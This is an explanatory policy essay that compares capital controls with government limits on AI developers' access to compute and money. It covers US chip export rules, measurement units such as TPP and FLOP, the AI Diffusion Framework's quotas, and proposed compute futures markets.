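# Capital controls as a model for limiting an AI developer's access to computing power and money

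## What are capital flow measures, and what would they control for an AI developer?

A capital flow management measure is a government rule designed to limit the movement of money across the country's borders. Some cap the amount, some tax the transaction, some require investors to keep their money in the country for a minimum time, and some require an official's permission first. Unless the rule is an outright ban, money still crosses the border, but in smaller amounts, later, or at a higher price.

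Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning organisations that train large AI models, also depend on outside resources, often from another country. They need compute, the computing power that trains and runs their models, and money to pay for it. The United States already restricts what some foreign developers can obtain from American suppliers. Most existing rules are of this kind, and they have little effect on American developers operating in the United States. Whether tools that slow flows of money could also slow a developer depends on what each tool does and on what compute and money the developer would otherwise obtain.

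### Why countries slow money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to those in crisis, holds that inflows of foreign money finance investment, spread risk and often bring technology and managerial skill. But a sudden surge of inflows pushes up the currency, makes borrowing easy and inflates the prices of houses and shares. If investors then withdraw their money, the country can fall into a financial crisis and a deep recession.

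Debt in foreign currency makes the fall worse. Suppose a company earns pesos and borrows a million dollars when a dollar costs ten pesos, so it owes ten million pesos. If foreign lenders leave and the dollar rises to fifteen pesos, the company owes fifteen million, but its income has not changed. If a thousand companies are in the same position, each one that buys dollars to repay its loan pushes the peso down a little further, which increases what the others owe in pesos. No company has a reason to consider this harm to the others when it borrows. Economists call this a pecuniary externality (a harm that people do to one another through prices), and it is the main theoretical argument for making foreign borrowing more expensive or scarcer than the market would.

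Some governments do seem to act on such worries. Baba, Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *Motivating Capital Controls*, tracked restrictions in 190 countries from 1999 to 2022. Governments that tightened limits on inflows tended to do so when the economy was overheating, the currency was overvalued or house prices were booming. But only a fairly small group of countries adjusts its rules with the economic cycle this way, and several earlier studies found no such pattern.

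### What counts as a capital flow measure

The IMF's *Guidance Note on the Liberalization and Management of Capital Flows* (2023) divides capital flow management measures into two groups. Residency-based measures, generally called capital controls, treat residents and non-residents of a country differently. British Columbia adopted one in August 2016, when it added a 15 percent transfer tax for foreign buyers of homes in Greater Vancouver. A ceiling on what a bank borrows from non-residents is another example. Measures in the second group are also designed to limit flows, but they don't distinguish between residents and non-residents. Many of them distinguish between currencies instead, such as a ceiling on the gap between a bank's foreign-currency assets and its foreign-currency debts.

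IMF staff decide whether a rule belongs on the list by looking first at its design. A rule qualifies if it treats international transactions less favourably than domestic ones, or if it applies only to international ones and restricts them. If the design leaves doubt, staff look at the circumstances, such as whether the government acted during a surge. The government's stated motive is not supposed to settle the question, but it sometimes seems to influence the decision. In 2011 South Korea restored a tax on the interest that foreigners earned from its government bonds. The change put foreign and domestic investors on equal terms, but the IMF lists it as a limit on inflows, partly because the government had announced that aim.

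The distinction between the two groups is also useful for AI. An export licence is the government permission a seller needs to supply a controlled item or service to a foreign destination or person. Licensing treats customers differently depending on where or who they are, much as a capital control does. A limit on the size of training runs that applied to every developer in a country, domestic or foreign, would be closer to the rule that banks must hold capital against their loans. The IMF does not normally count such prudential rules as capital flow measures, because they are meant to make banks more resilient, wherever the money comes from.

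Capital flow measures can also be divided by how they work, independently of the first division. The IMF's 2018 staff note *The IMF's Institutional View on Capital Flows in Practice* refers to administrative and price-based restrictions, and lists bans, limits, taxes and reserve requirements as examples. A price-based rule allows a transaction if the investor pays an extra cost, while an administrative rule forbids it, limits it or attaches conditions, whatever the investor would pay. A 2012 policy brief from the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on international finance, compares this to trade, where a tariff acts on the price of imports and a quota on their quantity.

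### Four tools

Four kinds of measure cover most of what a government might want to borrow from finance and apply to compute. The examples from Indonesia and Brazil appear in the IMF's guidance note, and the Argentine example appears in the *2020 Taxonomy of Capital Flow Management Measures (CFMs)*, an edition of the IMF's list of these measures.

| Tool | What the government sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
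| Cap | The largest permitted amount | Indonesia, 2011: banks' short-term foreign borrowing may not exceed 30 percent of their capital |
| Tax | An extra cost per transaction | Brazil, 2009: 2 percent on foreign money entering shares and debt securities |
| Minimum stay | The shortest permitted holding time | Indonesia, 2011: buyers of central bank bonds must hold them for six months |
| Approval requirement | Who may go ahead, case by case | Argentina, 2011: savers need the tax agency's authorisation to buy US dollars |

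The Argentine rule was meant to stop residents' savings from leaving the country, whereas the other three, in Indonesia and Brazil, held back money coming in.

This grouping is a simplification. The IMF lists individual measures by country, and its 2020 list uses many more labels, including bans, fees, stamp duties, reserve requirements (which oblige investors or banks to set aside part of a sum) and surrender requirements (which oblige exporters to hand over the foreign currency they earn). The labels also do not match the four tools neatly. In March 2013 Cyprus let depositors send up to €5,000 a day abroad with supporting documents and required approval for larger amounts. The IMF labels that rule both a limit and an approval requirement. The IMF's *2023 Taxonomy of Capital Flow Management Measures (CFMs)* labels a 2019 Argentine rule "Limit", although the rule mainly requires prior authorisation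 by the central bank. It gives the same label to another Argentine rule from that year, which made buyers of certain securities keep them for five days.

The roster isn't complete either. It includes only changes that IMF staff have discussed in published reports since 2012, and it omits older rules that have not changed. *Expanding the Landscape of Cross-Border Flow Restrictions* (Bergant, Fernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader dataset of more than 40,000 policy changes in 195 countries since 1950, classified using language models. It sorts restrictions into price-based, quantity-based and administrative types. Caps and bans count as quantity-based, while approvals and holding periods count as administrative. The paper also finds that governments rarely use one tool alone, as more than three-quarters of the changes came within 30 days of another by the same country. A cap or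 a tax on its own is therefore less typical than the table suggests.

### What an AI developer takes in from outside

A developer needs skilled people, data and good algorithms as well as compute, but governments have paid most attention to compute, partly because its use has grown so fast. The compute used to train leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Another reason is that officials can find compute and withhold it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that chips and their use are measurable (though choosing the units is harder) and that very few companies can supply the tools, factory machines and data centres on which the whole supply chain depends. A government with power over those companies can therefore restrict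 nearly every customer's access to compute.

Chips are the most tangible outside input. Training a large model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, and these specialised processors do many of them at once. A developer buys chips by the thousand, installs them in a data centre with power and cooling, and can then use them for years without needing anything essential from the seller.

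A developer can get the same computing power by renting chips instead of buying them. A cloud company owns the chips and the building, and the developer pays for time on the chips over the internet. If the data centre is in another country, the developer can use the chips without possessing them or having them shipped across a border, which export lawyers call remote access. The developer loses access when the contract ends.

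Other firms' models are also an input, because developers use existing models to write code, to produce or grade training material, and as a starting point for their own models. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell API access, which lets a developer send requests and receive the model's answers, paying from a prepaid balance of API credits. The owner can end API access at any time, but nobody can recall weights that a developer has downloaded.

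Developers raise money by selling shares, borrowing and charging customers, and they spend much of it on the other three inputs. Money is the only input to which capital flow measures could apply literally, whenever an investor and a developer are in different countries.

All four are flows, and limiting a flow doesn't affect what the developer already has: the chips in its own data centers, the weights it has trained or downloaded, and the cash in its account. How much this weakens a control depends on the developer's mix of buying and renting. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and plans to buy 50,000 more over the coming year. A cap that halves its purchases leaves it with 125,000 chips instead of 150,000, a loss of one-sixth. A competitor that planned to rent all 150,000 would have 75,000 under a rule that halved its rentals, a proportional loss three times as large.

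Economists worry more about short-term loans from abroad than about foreign-owned factories, because a lender may refuse to renew a loan but an owner can't move a factory overnight. Rented compute and API access resemble the loan in this respect, and purchased chips resemble the factory. A sudden stop would therefore do the most damage to the parts of a developer's work that depend on resources it doesn't own.

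### Different aims

Governments that limit capital flows are mostly protecting their own economies. Bergant and colleagues looked for the official reasons behind 153 measures that 41 countries had introduced, and a measure could have more than one. Fear of disruptive outflows figured in 37 percent of cases, worry about the exchange rate in 31 percent and fear of excessive borrowing in 22 percent. Geopolitics, which includes national security and sanctions, came to 13 percent. (These shares are a little soft. The researchers could identify motives from official statements for 117 of the measures and used ChatGPT to help with the rest.)

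The proportions are very different for compute. Lawfare's contributors list the aims as limiting misuse, supporting domestic industry and competing with other states, and they describe the Biden administration's export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment as an attempt to undercut Chinese access. The IMF calls a country where large flows originate a source and a country that receives them a recipient. Brazil in 2009 was a recipient protecting itself from inflows, while the United States is a source withholding chips from a recipient that wants them. The recipient's government therefore has a strong reason to help its developers evade the controls. A finance ministry that taxes inflows to its own market also has to deal with evasive investors, but not usually with a foreign state trying to get the money in.

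Some capital measures have a security motive, and these are the most similar to chip controls, but economists tend to leave them out. Bergant and colleagues removed national security restrictions, about 4 percent of the entries they had collected, from their main dataset, and the IMF does not consider itself the right place to debate the security case for such measures. Most of the evidence on how capital measures perform therefore comes from measures with other aims.

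The economic argument for capital controls also applies only partly to AI. A company that borrows dollars harms others through the exchange rate, and the harm is serious only because many companies do the same. A safety control on AI would rest on a simpler externality, since even one developer acting alone might train a system that injures people who had no say in it.

Another difference is that capital measures generally apply to classes of transactions, while compute controls can target one firm. Brazil taxed foreign purchases of shares and debt securities, whoever the buyer was, and Indonesia's cap scaled with each bank's capital. By contrast, the US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of named foreign companies and organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled goods without a licence. Even a general rule may have much the same effect if only a handful of developers can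 reach its threshold. Capital controls can also be applied case by case, as in the Greek crisis of 2015, when a committee approved or refused individual transfers abroad according to their urgency. But that committee was an emergency measure for a whole banking system, and a standing power over one company's computers gives officials a different kind of leverage. GovAI's researchers, who favour some governance of compute, warn that it can also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

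### Neighbouring comparisons

No published work seems to compare capital controls with compute controls tool by tool, though some draws on nearby fields. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) uses lessons from emissions trading and bank capital requirements, and concludes that an imperfect price on risky development is better than none. That model suits a rule for all developers, at home and abroad, better than it suits a border control. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* applies trade economics, including research on circumvention, to the US chip rules. It comes closer, since the G-24 itself explained capital controls by comparing them to tariffs and quotas, but trade policy deals mainly with goods that change hands once. Minimum stays and the risk of sudden withdrawal are features of finance, and their most likely counterparts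 are in rented compute and API access. The pairing of financial tools with AI rules therefore has to be built from two separate literatures, and its fit needs to be tested one tool at a time.

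## Can computing power be counted the way money is?

Every tool in the last section depends on a count. An official who holds depositors to €5,000 a day needs to know how many euros have gone, and a tax office needs an amount to multiply by its rate. With money this is so easy that it hardly comes up. There is one unit, and a published exchange rate converts other currencies into it. One euro is as good as another, a property that economists call fungibility. And when a bank sends money abroad it writes the transfer down, because the entry in its books is the transfer. (Banknotes in a suitcase are the exception.)

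Countries also keep a balance of payments, an account of their residents' purchases, sales, borrowing and lending abroad. Statisticians enter each transaction twice. If a firm imports a machine for a million dollars, one entry records the machine and another the payment, so the two sides should be equal. They never quite match, and statisticians record the difference as net errors and omissions. When it grows, a finance ministry can suspect that money is moving unseen. The account includes a developer's payments for compute rented abroad, as purchases of a service, but it records the dollars spent rather than the amount of computing.

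### Four units instead of one

Compute has no single unit. Four are in common use, and they measure different things.

| Unit | What it counts | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that a developer holds on a given date | Purchases and export licences |
| GPU-hours | One chip running for one hour | Cloud rental |
| FLOP | Arithmetic operations in a whole training run | Legal thresholds for models |
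| Total processing performance (TPP) | The top speed of one chip, adjusted for the size of the numbers it handles | US export rules |

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind of AI chip. A developer's chips are a stock, like an account balance, while the GPU-hours it uses are a flow, like monthly spending.

Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires assumptions about how the chips are used. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million GPU-hours. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the developer's software keeps them at 40 percent of their top speed, the run uses about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A team that reached only 25 percent would get 1.9 × 10²⁵ from the same chips for the same rent. Both runs would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European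 Union's AI Act. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that crossing this threshold brings extra duties for the developer but doesn't limit its access to compute.

Counting chips is simpler, but chips become more powerful over time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers two decades of Nvidia's data-centre chips and finds that their speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, doubled only about every 3.3 years. Over ten years, those rates multiply arithmetic speed by nearly 130 and bandwidth by about eight. A quota of 10,000 chips a year would therefore allow far more computing over time even if officials never changed it, and the increase would be larger for work limited by arithmetic speed than for work limited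 by memory bandwidth.

GPU-hours can't be stored. If a chip stands idle for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, compares them to electricity in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), since power companies can't buy electricity in bulk and store it for later either. This affects pricing, as 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. When oil for delivery in six months costs much more than oil today, traders buy oil now, store it and sell it later, which pulls the two prices together. They can't do this with GPU-hours.

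GPU-hours can't be stored, which partly helps a government. An investor who expects a tax on inflows next week can bring the money in this week, but a developer who expects a limit on rentals can't stock up on GPU-hours in the same way. The developer can still buy chips before the limit takes effect, or sign a long contract and hope that the rule exempts existing contracts.

Even the total value of AI computing is uncertain. The CFTC cites a July 2026 estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI chips installed at the end of 2025 yield computing worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year.

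### How US export rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, rates chips by their TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip could perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on the chip's data sheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Most AI chips can work with several bit lengths, and the formula uses the one that gives the highest result.

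An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, but the numbers are twice as long, so the TPP is the same. The export rules don't count the higher speed Nvidia advertises, 3,958 trillion operations a second, which applies only if at least two of every four numbers are zero.

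Including the bit length prevents a manufacturer from appearing to double a chip's speed by halving the precision of its arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of Nvidia's progress, for mixing 16-bit results for old chips with 4-bit results for new ones. The law's rate of progress is nearly double the rate they estimate.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, told companies to report computer clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, but it did not specify the bit length. The threshold could therefore mean about 50,000 H100s working on 8-bit numbers or about 100,000 working on 16-bit numbers.

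### Equal TPP, unequal use

Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it does arithmetic at the same speed. But its memory holds more data and can transfer about 4,800 gigabytes a second (GB/s), compared with 3,350 for the H100.

How much the difference in memory speed matters depends on the job. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To write an answer for one user, the chip has to read every weight from memory once for each token (a word or piece of a word). An H100 can do this about 48 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, which limits how many tokens each can write per second. The arithmetic units are idle for most of that time. Operators can avoid some of this idle time by answering many users at once, because one reading of the weights then serves all of them. Training processes a great deal of text at once, so arithmetic is more often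 the bottleneck and the two chips are closer to equal.

The figures below are approximate and come from the manufacturers' specifications. Nvidia made the H20 for China, its competitor AMD makes the MI325X, and the B200 belongs to the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
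| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits in the last column come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips. Under the new rule, it decides case by case for chips below both limits if the exporter meets certain conditions, including a cap on volume. It kept the presumption of refusal for other chips.

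BIS gives no reason for having two limits. One possible reason is that Nvidia had twice redesigned its chips to fit under the limits in force. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which matched its best chips at the time in arithmetic but had slower links. A year later BIS dropped link speed from its test and relied on TPP and on TPP per square millimetre of chip. Nvidia then produced the H20, which has about one-seventh of the TPP of an H100 but kept fast links and fast memory. In the example of the 70-billion-weight model, the H20 would be faster than the H100, with a limit of 57 tokens a second.

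In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, and extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds. The 2026 rule turns that improvised response into a general one by adding a second limit, on memory bandwidth. A limit on one measure won't restrain a manufacturer for long if it can lower that measure and keep the chip's other strengths. The rule's definitions also seem to be written with the next redesign in mind. A chip may reach its memory directly or over its links to other chips, and the exporter must count any memory bandwidth it leaves out of the total for one route in the total for the other.

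The choice of unit also changes how large a policy looks. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the recent rule change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. That is a 6.7-fold improvement for the buyer, which matches the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. But the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth. A Chinese developer that mostly trains models would gain a great deal from the switch, much more than one that mostly serves long answers to a few users at a time.

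Describing a chip therefore takes more work than describing a sum of money. A bank that wires a million dollars abroad has to state one number, while an exporter applying under the 2026 rule has to state the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, amount of memory in the package and peak power consumption, and explain any change in these since the product's launch. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample from every shipment.

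### Chips that work together

Ten thousand dollars buys the same amount whether it sits in one account or ten, but how useful chips are for training depends on how they are connected. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. If the links between them are slow, most of the chips sit idle most of the time. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that developers usually keep the chips in one place for this reason.

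Suppose a correction to each of a model's 70 billion weights takes two bytes, or 140 gigabytes in all. A 50 GB/s connection, typical between machines in an AI data centre, carries that in about three seconds. An ordinary one-gigabit internet line takes 19 minutes. If the chips need a few seconds of arithmetic between exchanges, training over the internet spends more than 99 percent of its time on communication. Biden's order took account of this by requiring reports only on clusters whose network carried more than 100 gigabits a second.

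Engineers have been reducing the penalty. In some methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of the changes. The American company Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using machines on three continents. In March 2026 a project called Covenant reported training a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), that run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1. It was still only one-twentieth of the European threshold, and such thresholds are meant for the largest models.

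Chips scattered across sites are worth less than chips in one building, but large companies can pay to narrow the gap. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta over dedicated fibre so that they could work on the same training job. The gap depends on the owner's network and software, and it is shrinking, so a regulator who counts only large clusters will miss more compute each year.

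### What a FLOP buys

Even if an official could count every operation in a training run exactly, the count would not determine what the developer gets from the run, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less arithmetic. An often-cited estimate is that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about two and a half times more efficient each year.

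In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the gains from better algorithms came from. They removed innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss. These experiments, together with published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, explained an improvement of less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run. Counting that effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold at the largest scale. So even the rate of improvement has no single value, because a developer with a small budget has gained far less from better algorithms than one with a huge budget.

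Inflation makes a fixed limit on money stricter over time, whereas gains in efficiency loosen a fixed limit on computing power. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a limit of €5,000 buys only about €4,700 worth of today's goods after two years. If training becomes two and a half times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would after two years permit a model that would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. A government that wanted to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering the limit. Ansari reports that some researchers instead want the European threshold raised to 10²⁶. They are responding to growth in the size of training runs, which brings more and more models over the current threshold. The Act lets officials change the threshold but has no formula for doing so.

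Exchange rates are no better as a guide, because developers get different amounts of capability from the same number of FLOP. Exchange rates move, but at any moment everyone who sells pesos for dollars gets roughly the same rate, and anyone can look it up. The capability a developer gets per FLOP depends on methods it keeps secret, and a developer that finds a better method has no reason to announce it. Statistical offices correct for inflation by sending people to record prices in shops, but nobody can inspect a competitor's training code to make a similar correction.

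### Who keeps the record

Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to banks. Ansari's survey of monitoring methods finds that they already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power use to bill customers and catch fraud. But each company sees only its own customers. A developer that splits a job among three providers looks like a medium-sized customer to each, and one that uses its own chips doesn't appear in any provider's records. Owned chips are like cash held outside banks, except that they may account for most of the computing power.

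Other evidence is less precise. Electricity meters show that a building is using a lot of power, but their readings can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Software that classifies workloads by their pattern of power and network use has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Its accuracy also falls when a job runs across several providers.

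The nearest thing to a bank's ledger would be a counter on the chip. H100s already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which would take another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. Until then, officials have to rely on the figures developers report. None of the schemes Ansari examined in the European Union, the United States and Britain had an independent way to check a reported training figure.

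There is no balance of payments for compute either. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry of AI chips as a possible measure. Since very few companies make these chips, an agency could take the number produced, subtract those that owners have scrapped, and compare the result with what owners declare. The gap would be a rough counterpart to errors and omissions in the balance of payments. The registry would cover the stock of chips, but not how they are used.

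### The case for treating compute as a commodity

Sastry and colleagues were much more optimistic in 2024. They argue that officials can find compute and have suppliers withhold it, and that it is also quantifiable because it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". They are comparing compute with the other ingredients of AI. A warehouse full of chips is easier to govern than an algorithm, a dataset or a trained model, which a person can copy at almost no cost and without leaving a trace.

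That argument still holds for what it compares. Counting chips at a factory gate or a border is feasible, and a data centre that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide. The claim that computing power can be "verified" has held up less well, given what Ansari found two years later. A cap or tax borrowed from finance would also need equal units, and being able to count chips does not make them equal. The paper lists progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of the approach.

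A newer argument comes from traders, who hope to make compute interchangeable by creating a market in it. Wheat and crude oil also vary in quality, and exchanges dealt with this by defining standard grades. CME Group (2026), which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, announced a similar plan for compute with the data firm Silicon Data in May 2026. In August it gave details of two futures contracts, which let buyers and sellers fix a price in advance. Each would represent a month's rent, based on an index of hourly rents for either the H100 or the B200. A CME executive called compute the currency of the AI era, according to 财联社's *AI算力开启金融化时代* (2026), a Chinese news report on the plan. In a statement carried by Markets Media, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, put compute in the same class as the commodities that powered the industrial economy.

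The market these contracts would track is still far from that. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said that two companies could pay very different prices for identical GPU compute, with no way to tell which had the better deal. The CFTC's preliminary view is that compute may lack fungibility, standardisation and liquidity (enough regular trading for prices to be reliable). Most compute, by value, is sold through private contracts, and prices vary by provider, region and type of contract. The industry hasn't agreed on a unit to trade, which might be an hour on a B200 or a quantity of tokens from a language model.

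Electricity is the best precedent for those who think computing power can be counted like money, because it can't be stored in bulk either and futures on it have traded for decades. But a kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produced it. Separate contracts for the H100 and B200 chips are more like two currencies, with an exchange rate that varies by computing job as well as from day to day.

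The contracts could still help a government tax rented compute. The tax needs a price to work from, and a public index would be harder for a provider and customer to falsify than a private invoice. The contracts would help less with a cap. The CFTC expects most of the early ones to settle in cash, so when one expires the losing side pays the winner and no computing changes hands. Such trading can establish the price of a typical H100-hour even if H100-hours still differ from one another.

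CME Group had planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026 but didn't get approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Its chief executive, Terry Duffy, had already questioned the long review in August, when the prediction-market company Kalshi was offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). The CFTC then extended its review of the two contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). By the end of October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions, and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

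## Can a government cap the volume of computing power?

To run a quota, a government has to set a total, decide whose transactions count against it, and divide it among applicants. China did this for nearly two decades with foreign money entering its stock market. Under the Qualified Foreign Institutional Investor scheme, which began in 2002, one agency decided which foreign funds and banks could take part, and another, the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, gave each of them a quota in dollars. For most of its first decade, the scheme was almost the only way for foreigners to buy yuan-priced shares on mainland exchanges.

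The quota limited the money that an institution brought into China. A fund with a quota of $500 million could bring in that much and buy shares, and it broke no rule if the shares doubled in value. A separate ceiling on the whole scheme reached $300 billion in January 2019, but at the end of that August the 292 institutions in the scheme held quotas of only about $111 billion in total. By then the overall ceiling restrained nobody, though a single fund could still run out of its own quota. Foreigners could also buy many of the same shares through brokers in Hong Kong, under an arrangement with its own limits. China abolished the investor quotas in 2020.

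### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS applied the same idea to chips. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion limited what customers outside the United States could buy. It covered chips made abroad with American technology as well as chips made in America, which mattered because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. American developers could still buy unlimited numbers of chips for use in the United States.

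The Framework sorted other countries into three groups. Companies based in 18 allied countries, such as Japan, Germany and Britain, could buy advanced chips for use there without a national limit. BIS would refuse licences by default for arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The remaining countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, formed a middle group. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that this group included both Switzerland and Saudi Arabia.

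Every country in the middle group received the same allocation, 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Under the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS would add up the TPP of all the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025. It would presume that it should approve each new application until the total reached the allocation, and would refuse applications after that. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, so a country that had bought early kept its advantage.

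The text did not reserve shares for particular buyers, so the allocation would have gone to whoever applied first. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, which made it harder to claim part of the allocation without a real sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also planned to publish a running total for each country, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A developer that saw its country's total approaching 790 million would have had good reason to order early, even if it did not need the chips yet.

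Giving every country the same amount is easy to administer but produces odd results. Malta and India were both in the middle group, where the allocation came to roughly one H100 for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 29,000 in India. A government could double its country's allocation by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

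Several kinds of purchase fell outside the national allocation altogether. These were the limits for chips going to a middle-group country:

| Buyer | Limit | In H100s | Counts against the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer, with a licence | 790 million TPP for the whole country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Customer placing small orders | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 1,700 | No |
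| Vetted operator, approved for one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | No |
| Vetted operator from the United States or an allied country, approved worldwide | 7 percent of its own total computing power in any one middle-group country | Varies | No |

Thirty unrelated companies that each used the exemption for small orders in full for one year would have imported 807 million TPP, more than the country's allocation for three years, without using any of that allocation. A single developer couldn't have imported that much by creating thirty subsidiaries, because BIS would have counted them all as one customer under their ultimate parent. The chips would therefore have been split among thirty separate companies. That would suit businesses that want to run AI models, but it would be much less useful for training a large one.

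Vetted operators were data-centre companies that had met BIS's conditions on security and on ties to the arms-embargoed countries. The allowance for an operator approved in a single country was the closest the Framework came to capping an individual developer's compute, because it applied to each company separately. BIS set the allowance to stay about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

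Operators with worldwide approval had no fixed ceiling, but they could place at most a quarter of their computing power outside the United States and the allied countries. Those based in the United States also had to keep at least half of their computing power there. This was the only part of the Framework that limited where American companies could put their own chips.

BIS never enforced any of these caps. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date BIS announced that it would rescind the Framework and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It formally removed most of the text only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The new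 rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which is an approval requirement rather than a national quota. The Framework is therefore useful as an example of how to design a cap on compute, but not as evidence of how such a cap affects developers.

### What a fixed cap allows as chips improve

Dividing 790 million by the H100's TPP of about 15,800 gives 50,000 chips, which is also the White House's figure. Some other published conversions are wrong, a problem that a quota in dollars would have avoided. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) equated the allocation with 50,000 A100s, but the A100 is an older Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 5,000, so the allocation would have covered about 158,000 of them. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, argued that the allocation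 might cover only 24,950 H100s, but it used the higher advertised speed, which the export rules don't count.

With newer chips the same allocation buys fewer units:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips within 790 million TPP | Their combined memory bandwidth (million GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 168 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 50,000 | 240 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 | 176 |

If BIS had set the cap at 50,000 chips of any kind, a country could have bought 50,000 B200s, which total 1.8 billion TPP, more than twice the actual cap. Counting in TPP prevents this, but a buyer can still get more of whatever TPP doesn't measure. For example, a country that chose H200s over H100s would have gained 43 percent more memory bandwidth without using more of its allocation.

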